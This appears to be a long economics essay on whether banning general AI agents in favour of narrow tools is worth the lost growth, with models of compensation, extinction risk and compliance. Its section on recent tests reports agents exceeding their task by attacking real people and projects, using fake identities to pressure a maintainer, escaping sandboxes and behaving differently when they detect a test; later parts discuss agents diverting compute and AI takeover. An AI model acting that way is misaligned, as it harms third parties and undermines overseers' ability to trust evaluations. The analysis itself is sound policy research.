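| 10 (high) | 1.2 | 10% |

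The last two columns express the same amount in different units. At a discount rate of 8 percent, Tool World's output over the whole period is worth about 12 times 2025 output, and 10 percent of that is 1.2 years of 2025 output. For the United States, Sytsma puts this lowest figure at about $32 trillion.

A more cautious planner needs less compensation because Agent World's advantage comes largely from a minority of extremely good runs, and a risk-averse planner gives these less weight. Suppose that Tool World is certain to produce 100, while Agent World is equally likely to produce 110 or 200. Agent World's average is 155, so a risk-neutral planner would want compensation of 55 percent. At a risk aversion of 2, the certainty equivalent of Agent World is 142, and the compensation falls to 42 percent. At 10, the planner considers almost only the worse outcome, so the certainty equivalent is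 119 and the compensation is 19 percent.

The model contains no catastrophes, so the planner is cautious only about how much agents will add. If some runs of Agent World ended in disaster, a risk-averse planner would oppose agents much more strongly.

Compensation of one to three years' output also looks small beside an economy 3.55 times as large. This is partly because the worlds diverge late, and at a discount rate of 8 percent a dollar of output in 2045 is worth only 21 cents today. At 3 percent it would be worth 55 cents, and the required compensation would be considerably higher.

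The calculation also stops in 2045, when the gap is widest. In a footnote, Sytsma lets the gap in growth continue forever and gets 2.4 to 7.7 times 2025 output. The extension uses a standard formula, which divides next year's gain by the discount rate minus the growth rate. At a discount rate of 8 percent, a gain of $1 trillion that grows by 6 percent a year is worth 1 ÷ (0.08 − 0.06), or $50 trillion. At 7 percent growth it is worth $100 trillion, and at 8 percent or more the sum is infinite. Some runs of Agent World grow faster than 8 percent, so the formula can't extend them at their full growth rate. The footnote doesn't explain how the calculation handles these runs, and the upper figure of 7.7 depends heavily on that choice.

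These figures also measure output rather than welfare. Apart from discounting, the method counts an extra dollar in 2045 as much as one in 2025, even in runs where people have become several times richer, so it overstates the loss. But the model also leaves out any years of life that agents would add through better medicine.

### Agents without bottlenecks

In Agent World, an agent can replace any worker, and the work that remains never holds the economy back. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) finds that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth on this assumption. So the size of the gap depends heavily on what the model assumes about bottlenecks.

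In the earlier example of nine agents per worker, effective labour in Sytsma's equation becomes ten times as large and output rises to 4.5 times its old level. Now suppose that agents can do only office work, which makes up half of all work by cost, and that σ between office work and physical work is 0.3. Even if every office worker moved to physical work and did it as well as those already there, effective labour would be only 2.7 times as large, and output would rise to only 1.9 times its old level. Adding more agents would hardly help, since physical work would still be scarce.

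Sytsma says that agents' labour includes robots and sensors as well as computers. But in the model, the number of agents depends only on computing hardware, and the range for χ is based on the computation a brain needs. The model therefore assumes that the robot body an agent needs to lay bricks costs almost nothing. This assumption would be more realistic if robots could do general physical work by around 2030, as Peter McCluskey forecasts, although someone would still have to build and pay for them.

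He acknowledges that perfect substitution may exaggerate growth, and cites studies in which present-day AI works alongside people more than it replaces them. If that continued, the number of human workers would limit growth in Agent World much as it does in Tool World. *GATE* (2025), a model that links investment in AI to automation and growth, lets users choose how strongly AI and human work depend on each other. Running both worlds under a range of such settings would be a better test than assuming either extreme.

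### What if the tools were stronger?

The model makes pessimistic assumptions about tools and optimistic ones about agents. Tools can raise a researcher's productivity by at most 90 percent, and they don't improve between 2025 and 2045, though the hardware that agents run on gets 26 times cheaper. Sytsma bases the range of productivity gains from tools on estimates that AI raises productivity by 14 to 60 percent in various occupations. The source he cites for these estimates is a 2018 OpenAI post about the growth of computing power in AI training, which is presumably a mistake.

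Newer but weak evidence suggests that the upper limit may already be too low. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, more than half of them researchers, academics or doctoral students. The median respondent reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast, according to *METR’s latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026). People may overestimate how much AI helps them. By early 2026 the leading AI products also included coding agents, so some of the reported gain may come from systems that confinement would forbid.

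Counts of scientific papers don't settle the question either. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who seemed to have adopted AI posted 36 to 60 percent more preprints, depending on the field. But they dated adoption from the first paper that a detector flagged as AI-assisted, and people who are writing more papers are more likely to have one flagged, as *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) explains. Simulations produced similar increases even when AI had no effect. More papers also may not mean more ideas. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites research in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers, while the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by nearly 5 percent.

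Sytsma did not try stronger tools, but his equation for ideas makes this easy to do. The recalculation that follows is not part of his study. Let tools multiply research effort by m from 2025 onwards, with a constant number of researchers. Technology, starting at 1, then reaches

A = (1 + 0.55 × 0.009 × 20 × m)^(1/0.55)

after 20 years. Without AI, m is 1 and technology reaches 1.19. With m = 5 it reaches 2.08, which is 1.75 times the level without AI. With m = 10 it reaches 3.49, or 2.9 times that level. If the number of researchers grows by about 2.4 percent a year, as it does in the model, the ratios are 2.0 and 3.6.

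Much depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. The model's equation represents this with an exponent of 0.55, for which Sytsma cites Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), but their figures for the whole US economy imply a much higher one. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* estimates that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while the growth it produced had fallen by nearly half. Each researcher's contribution to growth had therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year, while productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an exponent of 3.4 using unrounded figures. With that exponent, doubling technology makes further growth more than ten times as hard to achieve.

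The table shows technology in 2045 as a multiple of its level without AI.

| Research effort with tools | Constant number of researchers | Researchers increase by 2.4% a year | Constant number of researchers, exponent of 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (middle of the model's range) | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 1.9 times (top of the model's range) | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| 5 times | 1.75 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
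| 10 times | 2.9 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

Output rises less than technology at first because firms need time to add capital. With a saving rate of 25 percent, tools that multiply research by five would make output in 2045 about 1.5 to 1.7 times as large as it would be without AI. Tools that multiply research by ten would make it about 2.4 to 2.7 times as large. In Agent World, median growth makes the economy 1.7 times as large. Very strong tools could therefore match or beat the Agent World median, though not the average of 3.68 times.

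With the exponent of 3.4, even a tenfold increase in research would raise output by at most half. Agent World would grow more slowly too, since it also relies on research, but it would still have its agents' labour. So if Bloom and colleagues are right, tools close much less of the gap. The model is very sensitive to this exponent. Sytsma varies it by at most 0.03 either way and finds that a change of 0.01 can shift the gap in growth by nearly a percentage point.

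Whether such tools are plausible depends on how much research work they could take over. By the formula for research with a fixed budget, AI would have to take over 55 percent of all research work to make it five times as fast if σ is 0.5, and 68 percent if σ is 0.3. Making it ten times as fast would require 68 and 80 percent, respectively. Single-domain models are far from doing that across the economy. Question-answering models might come closer, but laboratories would still have to speed up the remaining work.

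The recalculation also assumes that the tools were at full strength in 2025, which they were not. If they reached full strength only in 2035, a fivefold increase in research would raise technology in 2045 to 1.35 times its level without AI, and a tenfold increase would raise it to 1.9 times that level.

The comparison may also favor tools too much. Under the printed equations, raising research effort by half should make output 6 to 8 percent larger by 2045, yet the average gain in the simulations is 3 percent. Sytsma says that the initial growth of 0.9 percent already includes some help from AI, which may explain the difference. A country that allowed agents would also have the stronger tools. If agents did nearly all the research, better tools for people would add little. But if there were few agents, Agent World would gain almost as much from the tools as Tool World, and banning agents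 would still mean losing whatever they added.

### What the model leaves out

Agent World assumes that the problem of making agents safe has been solved. Every agent does useful work for people, and none causes an accident or has to be shut down. Sytsma acknowledges this and describes the results as only the benefits side of the comparison. But if safe agents need constant supervision, or if companies have to test them for years before using them, Agent World would grow more slowly even if nothing went wrong.

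The model has no limit on electricity either, though some runs contain thousands of agents for every person. It also assumes that the switch to agents causes no unemployment or political resistance. His later paper, *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (2025), compares AI with electricity and the internet, whose economic effects took time to appear. A similar delay would push much of the gap beyond 2045.

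The model also has only one economy. If one country confined AI and its rivals did not, it could fall far behind them in wealth and power, a loss that the model cannot measure. But it might also benefit from their discoveries, such as a cure or a better battery developed by agents abroad. Tool World includes no such benefit, so a single country could lose less output than the model implies, even if it lost influence to its rivals.

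Total output also doesn't show who would receive the gains. In the example with nine agents per worker, output is 4.5 times as large, but people supply a tenth of the labour. If everyone earns what their work adds to output, as the standard theory assumes, wages fall to 45 percent of their old level. They return to that old level once capital has also grown tenfold, but rise no further without better technology. Nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of agents and capital. Until wages recovered, workers who owned neither would be worse off unless the government taxed those owners and shared out the money.

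## How much risk would confinement remove?

Confinement is worth its cost only if it makes a catastrophe less likely. The amount to estimate is

risk removed = existential risk with general agents − existential risk under confinement

Some risk would remain under confinement, because people could misuse the permitted tools and someone could build general agents despite the ban. If general agents brought a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe and confinement lowered it to 1 percent, the policy would remove 4 percentage points of risk.

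In slides for a February 2026 talk, Charles Jones distinguishes two dangers of AI. The first is bad actors, who might use AI to design a deadly virus. He notes that nuclear weapons are manageable because so few people have them. The second is what he calls "alien intelligence", and he quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "How do we retain power over entities more powerful than us, forever?" Confinement mainly addresses the second danger.

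### Why agents might be more dangerous

Developers train agents by rewarding results, and an agent can learn to get those results in ways nobody wanted. A forecaster can ignore a bad forecast from a hurricane model, but an agent can act on its own mistake before anyone has checked it. A company can also run thousands of copies of one agent, all with the same flaws.

People could lose control even if every agent did as its owner asked. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago argues that governments and companies would have little reason to look after people whose work they no longer needed. He quotes Matthew Barnett's earlier guess of a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years. Barnett thinks investments and welfare payments could still support people, but he has also said people might lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution.

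### Evidence from recent tests

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw agents use unapproved means to pursue a task. The task was a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the open internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

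The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, the prompt wrongly implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

AISI (2026) published a follow-up in October on what had gone wrong in the model itself. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5. So teaching a model which actions are harmful may not be enough to prevent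 them.

Other evidence is more reassuring. After learning that Claude models had broken into real systems during four other tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look, so the search does not imply a rate of four in 481 million.

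In controlled tests, Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.2, was also less likely to escape its sandbox, the sealed-off computer environment where developers test a model (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low.

"Low" is the judgement of the company that sells the model, and it is a higher rating than in the summer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version raised the rating of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents. Good test results are also harder to trust when a model can tell that it is being tested. In 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect what it did (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026).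 Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the results, or in which direction.

Newer models are not always better behaved. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

These incidents are good evidence that agents sometimes go far beyond their instructions, but weak evidence about extinction, which would take much more capable agents. A low rating for today's models does not establish how those agents would behave. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

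### Estimates of extinction risk

Estimates of the risk from future AI differ more than fiftyfold. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) spent months debating threats to humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent, a gap that the debate hardly narrowed.

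AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power within 100 years was 5 percent. The average was about 14 percent because a minority gave very high estimates. Geoffrey Hinton said in December 2024 that the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years was 10 to 20 percent. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction.

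Jones suggests that the risk from AI is at least as large as the 0.3 percent mortality risk he gives for Covid, though he does not offer a forecast.

These estimates are opinions, and they can't be checked against a record because no AI catastrophe has happened. The two surveys also predate agents that can work alone for hours. The estimates cover every way AI could cause a disaster, including misuse of systems that confinement would permit, so they are closer to an upper limit on the risk confinement could remove. A superforecaster who believes the 0.38 percent figure should expect the policy to remove less than half a percentage point, while Hinton could expect it to remove ten or more.

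Developers would also take some precautions without a ban. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy where agents can divert computing power from useful work to tasks their owners never authorised. Diversion makes useful computing scarcer and so more valuable, which gives agents in the model a reason to divert less. But each firm ignores the risk its agents impose on everyone else, so moving a little spending from extra AI capacity to checking what agents do can reduce the shared risk without reducing useful output. If such checks cut the risk from agents from 5 to 3 percent, and a ban would leave 1 percent, the ban would remove 2 percentage points of risk instead of 4.

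Pinter's numbers can't say how large the effect is. He asked AI models to supply plausible values, which implied little diversion "for now".

### Misuse of narrow tools

The most serious danger from narrow scientific tools is in biology, because a model that can design useful proteins might also help someone design harmful ones.

General models and specialised ones help different attackers. A general model can explain unfamiliar work to a beginner. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A specialised design tool is little use to someone who can't make what it designs, but it might let an expert do more. Strict confinement would remove the help that general models give beginners, but experts could still use the specialised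 tools. The looser form, which permits chatbots, would leave both kinds of help available unless the chatbots refused dangerous requests.

Regulators could reduce this risk by controlling the tools themselves. One method is to leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well on protein models that anyone can download, without much damage to their other abilities, but that further training might undo it. Another method is to let only approved users use a tool. That works less well if a coding agent can rebuild the tool from a published paper, a possibility that AISI has also investigated. To the extent that agents can do this, banning coding agents would make controls on biological tools more effective.

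In the 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 at 1 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.01 percent. Only part of that risk would come from AI. Both groups thought AI itself was the larger danger, which suggests that confinement could remove most of the risk if everyone complied.

### Why harm may come sooner than benefit

The bottlenecks that limit AI's benefits may not limit its harms. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that AI brings large gains only after it has strengthened nearly every link in the chain, while an attacker needs to damage only one. He gives the example of a bad actor using an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

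In the weak-link production function, damage to one link can lower output far more than an improvement to it can raise output. Consider an economy with 20 links of equal cost share, an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, and no movement of workers or equipment between links. Making one link infinitely productive raises total output by 2 percent, while cutting one link's output to a tenth reduces the total by 65 percent. At σ = 0.5, the gain is 5 percent and the loss is 31 percent.

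People would rush to repair the broken link, so most such losses would be temporary. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. But a pandemic can kill people before anyone repairs anything, and a permanent loss of control could not be repaired at all.

If a single capable agent could do great damage, the world might face much of the danger from AI decades before it received most of the gains. A ban in those early decades would then remove more risk for each unit of benefit lost. A Princeton summary (2026) of Jones and Tonetti's work suggests that the 75-year delay before explosive growth in their slow run may give humanity time to deal with AI's existential risks. That suggestion is weaker if the danger comes early, because the delay applies to the benefits.

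### Would the ban hold?

A national ban would not bind other countries, and the leading closed models are not far ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that two of the best open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Both models come from Chinese companies. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, banned agents could be available everywhere within a year. No law can recall copies that people have already downloaded, so confinement can only remove the risk from agents more capable than the ones already released.

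In *The future of AI is already written*, the founders of Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), argue that agents able to replace workers are inevitable, because they are so much more useful than tools that no ban could last. A factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms, while a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one at a time. They accept that countries have restricted nuclear power, which has good substitutes, and human cloning, which would take decades to give anyone an advantage. But they argue that when a technology brings quick and overwhelming gains, bans only delay it. They cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early 19th century, when smugglers took the designs abroad, and the US government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which it gave up within about five years.

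Drago replies that societies have often steered technology. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never on carts. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for years before they could compete with coal. AI also depends on a small number of very skilled researchers, who could choose to build something else, such as "AlphaFold for everything". Workers who want to keep their jobs would pay for tools that make them more productive. He adds that the inevitability claim is impossible to disprove, because its defenders can always say that a technology people gave up didn't offer a large enough advantage.

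Like the founders of Mechanize, Drago has a commercial interest in the argument, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that act for individual users. His alternative includes such agents, so he is not defending strict confinement. His solar example is also weaker than it looks, because a solar panel produces the same electricity as a coal plant, but a protein model cannot do an accountant's job.

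Barnett and colleagues' main example, nuclear weapons, partly supports the view that restrictions can work. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Restrictions did not abolish the weapons, but they limited how many countries have them. AI is probably easier to restrict than encryption but harder than uranium, because training a leading model takes enormous data centres that inspectors could find, while a finished model is a file that anyone can copy.

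The temptation to break a ban also grows with the benefit lost by keeping it. Confinement would be fairly easy to maintain if bottlenecks are tight, because little benefit would be lost. The looser the bottlenecks, the greater the loss, and the more likely Barnett and colleagues are to be right that somebody will defect.

### What partial compliance does

Suppose ten developers of equal size would build general agents and together add 4 percentage points to existential risk. If some obey a ban, their customers lose the benefit of agents, but how much risk the ban removes depends on which developers disobey it and how the danger arises.

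| Developers that obey | Benefit lost, as a share of the loss if all obey | Risk removed if all ten are equally dangerous | Risk removed if a careless developer disobeys | Risk removed if one developer is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| 9 | 90% | 3.6 points | 1.8 points | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | 2 points | 1 point | 0 |

In the middle column, risk falls in proportion to benefit, so a partial ban removes as much risk for each unit of benefit lost as a complete one. The next column assumes that nine careful developers account for 0.2 points of risk each and a careless one for the other 2.2. Careful developers are probably more likely to obey, and if all nine do but the careless one doesn't, the world gives up 90 percent of the benefit to remove 45 percent of the risk. The last column assumes a 4 percent chance that agents of this kind are impossible to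 control, whoever builds them. In that case, one developer that ignores the ban is enough to cause the catastrophe, and the ban can at most delay it.

The table covers the case where customers of the nine developers go without agents. If they all switched to the careless developer instead, nobody would lose much benefit, but the ban could do harm. If the danger from that developer grew in proportion to its sales, the total risk would reach about 20 percent, five times the risk without a ban.

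## How should the lost benefit be weighed against the risk?

Even a ban that everyone obeyed would be a mistake if people valued what agents could do for them more than the safety they gained. Comparing the two requires a common scale for output and survival. Economists derive one from the choices people make between money and small risks of death, such as accepting a dangerous job for higher pay. Charles Jones applies this scale to human extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

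### A gamble on growth

In the simplest version of the model, society chooses how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and brings a chance δ of killing everyone. All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount for ever. The chance of survival is e^(−δT), so society chooses T to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀ × e^(gT)

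Here c₀ is today's consumption, u(c) is a person's well-being in a year, and being dead counts as zero. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the stopping rule

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000, so the ratio is about 6. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. Society should therefore run the AI until the value of life reaches g/δ.

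How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. The utility functions are

u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū − 1 / ((γ − 1) × c^(γ−1)), if γ is above 1

With today's consumption set to 1, a value of life of 6 requires the constant ū to be 6 when γ is 1, 7 when γ is 2, and 6.5 when γ is 3. The table shows the best choice when AI adds 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk of extinction each year.

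| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With log utility, the value of life is 6 + log c, so it reaches 10 when log c has risen by 4, a 55-fold increase in consumption. That increase takes 40 years of AI, and society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange. At γ = 2, the value of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher.

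If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ falls to 5. The value of life is already above that, so society should never turn the AI on, even with log utility. Jones says he made up both risk figures. The model also assumes that an economy without AI never grows, which makes the gamble look better than it is.

The log result depends on well-being having no upper limit. Each doubling of consumption adds about 0.7 to a yearly well-being of 6, however rich people already are. At γ = 2, well-being can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would raise it by only a sixth. Jones prefers values of γ above 1, partly because log utility implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption.

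### Tools against agents

Jones compares AI with no AI, but his utility functions can also compare agents with narrow tools. The calculations below are not in his paper. Suppose that agents would make consumption 3.55 times as large as tools would, which is RAND's average ratio for output in 2045. Let r be the extra chance of extinction that agents bring. Agents are just worth the risk when

(1 − r) × u(3.55) = u(1), so r = 1 − u(1) / u(3.55)

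Well-being with tools, u(1), is 6 in every case. With log utility, agents raise well-being to 6 + log 3.55, or 7.27, so the acceptable risk is 1 − 6/7.27, or 17 percent. At γ = 2, well-being with agents is 7 − 1/3.55, or 6.72, and the acceptable risk is 11 percent. At γ = 3, it is 6.5 − 1/(2 × 3.55²), or 6.46, and the acceptable risk is 7 percent.

The next table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the gap.

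| Consumption with agents, relative to tools | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.17 times (Jones and Tonetti's static formula, σ = 0.3) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| 1.65 times (RAND's median growth rates after 20 years) | 7.7% | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| 3.55 times (RAND's average ratio) | 17% | 11% | 7% |
| Infinite | Anything below 100% | 14% | 7.7% |

When the gap is small, the acceptable risk is roughly the percentage gain divided by six, whatever γ is. But γ matters more than the size of the gap once the gap is large. At γ = 3, agents that made people infinitely rich would justify only slightly more risk than agents that made them 3.55 times as rich, so much of the dispute over explosive growth would not affect the decision.

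These figures also depend on the value of life. Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), puts American consumption at $56,000 per person, which makes a year of life worth about 4.5 years' consumption instead of 6. The acceptable risk for a 3.55-fold gap at γ = 2 then rises from 11 to 14 percent.

A lasting 3.55-fold gap is a strong assumption. RAND's ratio applies only to 2045, but the calculation assumes that people get the whole gain on the first day and keep it forever. It also assumes that consumption with tools stays at today's level, although ordinary growth would make people richer and so less in need of what agents add.

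A more realistic version assumes that consumption grows by 2 percent a year with tools. Agents speed up growth so that after 20 years consumption is 3.55 times what it would be with tools, and the ratio then stays constant. Each year counts for 2 percent less than the year before, a rate taken from Jones that combines impatience with the chance of dying. The acceptable risk falls to 13 percent with log utility, 4.0 percent at γ = 2 and 1.7 percent at γ = 3. If the gap closed immediately after 2045, perhaps because better tools caught up, the figures would be 2.7, 1.6 and 1.0 percent.

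RAND's compensation measure leads to a similar result. Jones calculates that if a life is worth $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000, or about 1.2 years of output per person, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. RAND's planner would need 1.2 to 2.8 years of output as compensation for accepting tools instead of agents. At Jones's rate, confinement would make up for that loss if it reduced extinction risk by about 1 to 2.4 percentage points.

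### Who delivers the longer lives

Better medicine changes these results far more than faster growth does. In a fuller version of the model, Jones lets AI reduce mortality as well as raise growth, in return for a single risk of extinction at the start. At γ = 2, and with his other assumptions, total welfare is

U = 7 / (0.01 + m) − 1 / (0.01 + m + g)

where m is the yearly death rate and g is the growth rate. The 0.01 is the discount rate minus the birth rate. Without AI, m is 1 percent and g is 2 percent, which gives 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10 percent and leaves mortality alone, welfare is 341.7 and the acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. If AI also halves mortality to 0.5 percent, welfare is 458 and the acceptable risk is 29 percent. At γ = 3, halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 1.9 to 26.5 percent.

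In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article for Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones rounds this to a jump "from 4 percent to 25 percent or even more". Extra consumption can improve each year of life only up to a limit, whereas lower mortality adds whole years. Halving mortality is a very large medical advance, however. With a constant death rate, it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

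The benefit lost through confinement depends on whether narrow tools could deliver the same advance. The table combines the 20-year path to a 3.55-fold gap with different assumptions about medicine.

| What happens to mortality | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change with either | 13% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Tools and agents both halve it at once | 13% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Agents halve it at once, tools 30 years later | 23% | 15% | 13% |
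| Only agents halve it | 38% | 28% | 26% |

If narrow tools can deliver the longer lives, the health gain is not a reason to favor agents. It even slightly strengthens the case for confinement when γ is 2 or 3, because people with long lives ahead of them have more to lose. If only agents can deliver the longer lives, health outweighs every other consideration. Agents keep a large part of that advantage if narrow tools can deliver the same gain but take 30 years longer.

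Ordinary medical progress has a much smaller effect on the acceptable risk. If agents raised life expectancy from 100 to 101 years and tools did not, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 would rise from 4.0 to 4.4 percent. But a 10 percent chance that agents alone would halve mortality would raise it to 7 percent. So a supporter of confinement has to be fairly confident either that tools can bring radical medical advances or that agents can't.

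The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk from AI, 0.38 percent, is below every figure in the table, so someone who shares it should allow agents. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent is well above the acceptable risk at γ = 2 or 3 unless agents have a large medical advantage. The survey median of 5 percent falls between these estimates, and small changes in the assumptions would reverse the decision. In each case, only the risk that a ban would remove should count.

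### A stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, reach a far more cautious conclusion. They break the risk into four questions: whether AI that can do all valuable work arrives (with probability p₁), whether it takes over the main decisions (p₂), whether its goals then conflict with human welfare (p₃), and, if they don't at first, whether it fails to correct its goals when problems appear later (p₄). The chance of catastrophe is

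p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every probability is one half, the total is 19 percent. A ban on general agents would reduce p₁. If it cut p₁ from 50 to 10 percent, the total would fall to about 4 percent.

Growiec and Prettner argue that growth can explode only after AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. In their scheme, very capable AI that leaves people in charge still raises growth, without existential risk from AI. If they are right, a rule that kept people in charge of important decisions could preserve much of the benefit that a ban on all agents would lose. But they expect competition to push companies and governments into giving up that control.

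In the main example, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, the discount rate is 3 percent, and γ, which measures the curvature of utility, is 1.5. Under these assumptions, society should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. The limit is 45 percent with log utility (γ = 1) and about 0.001 percent at γ = 2.

Most of the difference from Jones comes from how they value life. Their utility function sets well-being to zero at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with 6 years' in Jones. An American who consumes $40,000 a year would value one more year at $17 million. Replacing 430 with Jones's 6 and keeping their other numbers raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. The 0.28 percent figure is therefore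 a poor guide to policy, unless people value life far more than their choices suggest.

Growiec and Prettner's treatment of later dangers is more useful. Jones's fuller model has a single risk at the start, but an AI that behaves well at first could still cause a disaster decades later. They calculate that if a takeover were certain to lead to extinction eventually, society should accept the takeover only if extinction came at least 196 years later. If the yearly danger kept rising with consumption, society should never accept the risk at γ = 1.5. These results use the same extreme value of life, but delayed risks would lower Jones's limits too.

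They also ask how much society should pay to make AI safe if nobody can stop it. Even with log utility, removing a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction is worth giving up 87.5 percent of consumption every year. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because at 30 percent annual growth, consumption would return to today's level in about seven years.

### People alive now

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it then increases expected lifespan if

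(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Discounting future years of life greatly lowers the higher figure for acceptable risk. At 3 percent a year, which Bostrom uses as a medium rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth less than twice as much as one of 40. The acceptable risk then falls to about 44 percent, which is still far above most estimates of the danger.

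The comparison changes if narrow tools can stop ageing, because people would then live just as long without superintelligence and could gain only a better life from it. If that life were 10 percent better, the acceptable risk would be 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9 percent. Bostrom acknowledges that specialised AI might produce effective anti-ageing treatments, which could justify launching superintelligence much later, but he doubts they would reduce mortality quickly.

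People of different ages have different interests even when they agree on the facts. Suppose agents would add 20 years to everyone's life. A student with 60 years left should accept a risk of up to 20/80, or 25 percent, while a pensioner with eight years left should accept up to 20/28, or 71 percent. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off strengthens the case for moving early, since the sick and the old can't wait. He rejects the view that a life is complete at about 70, which would give more weight to the young and their reasons for caution.

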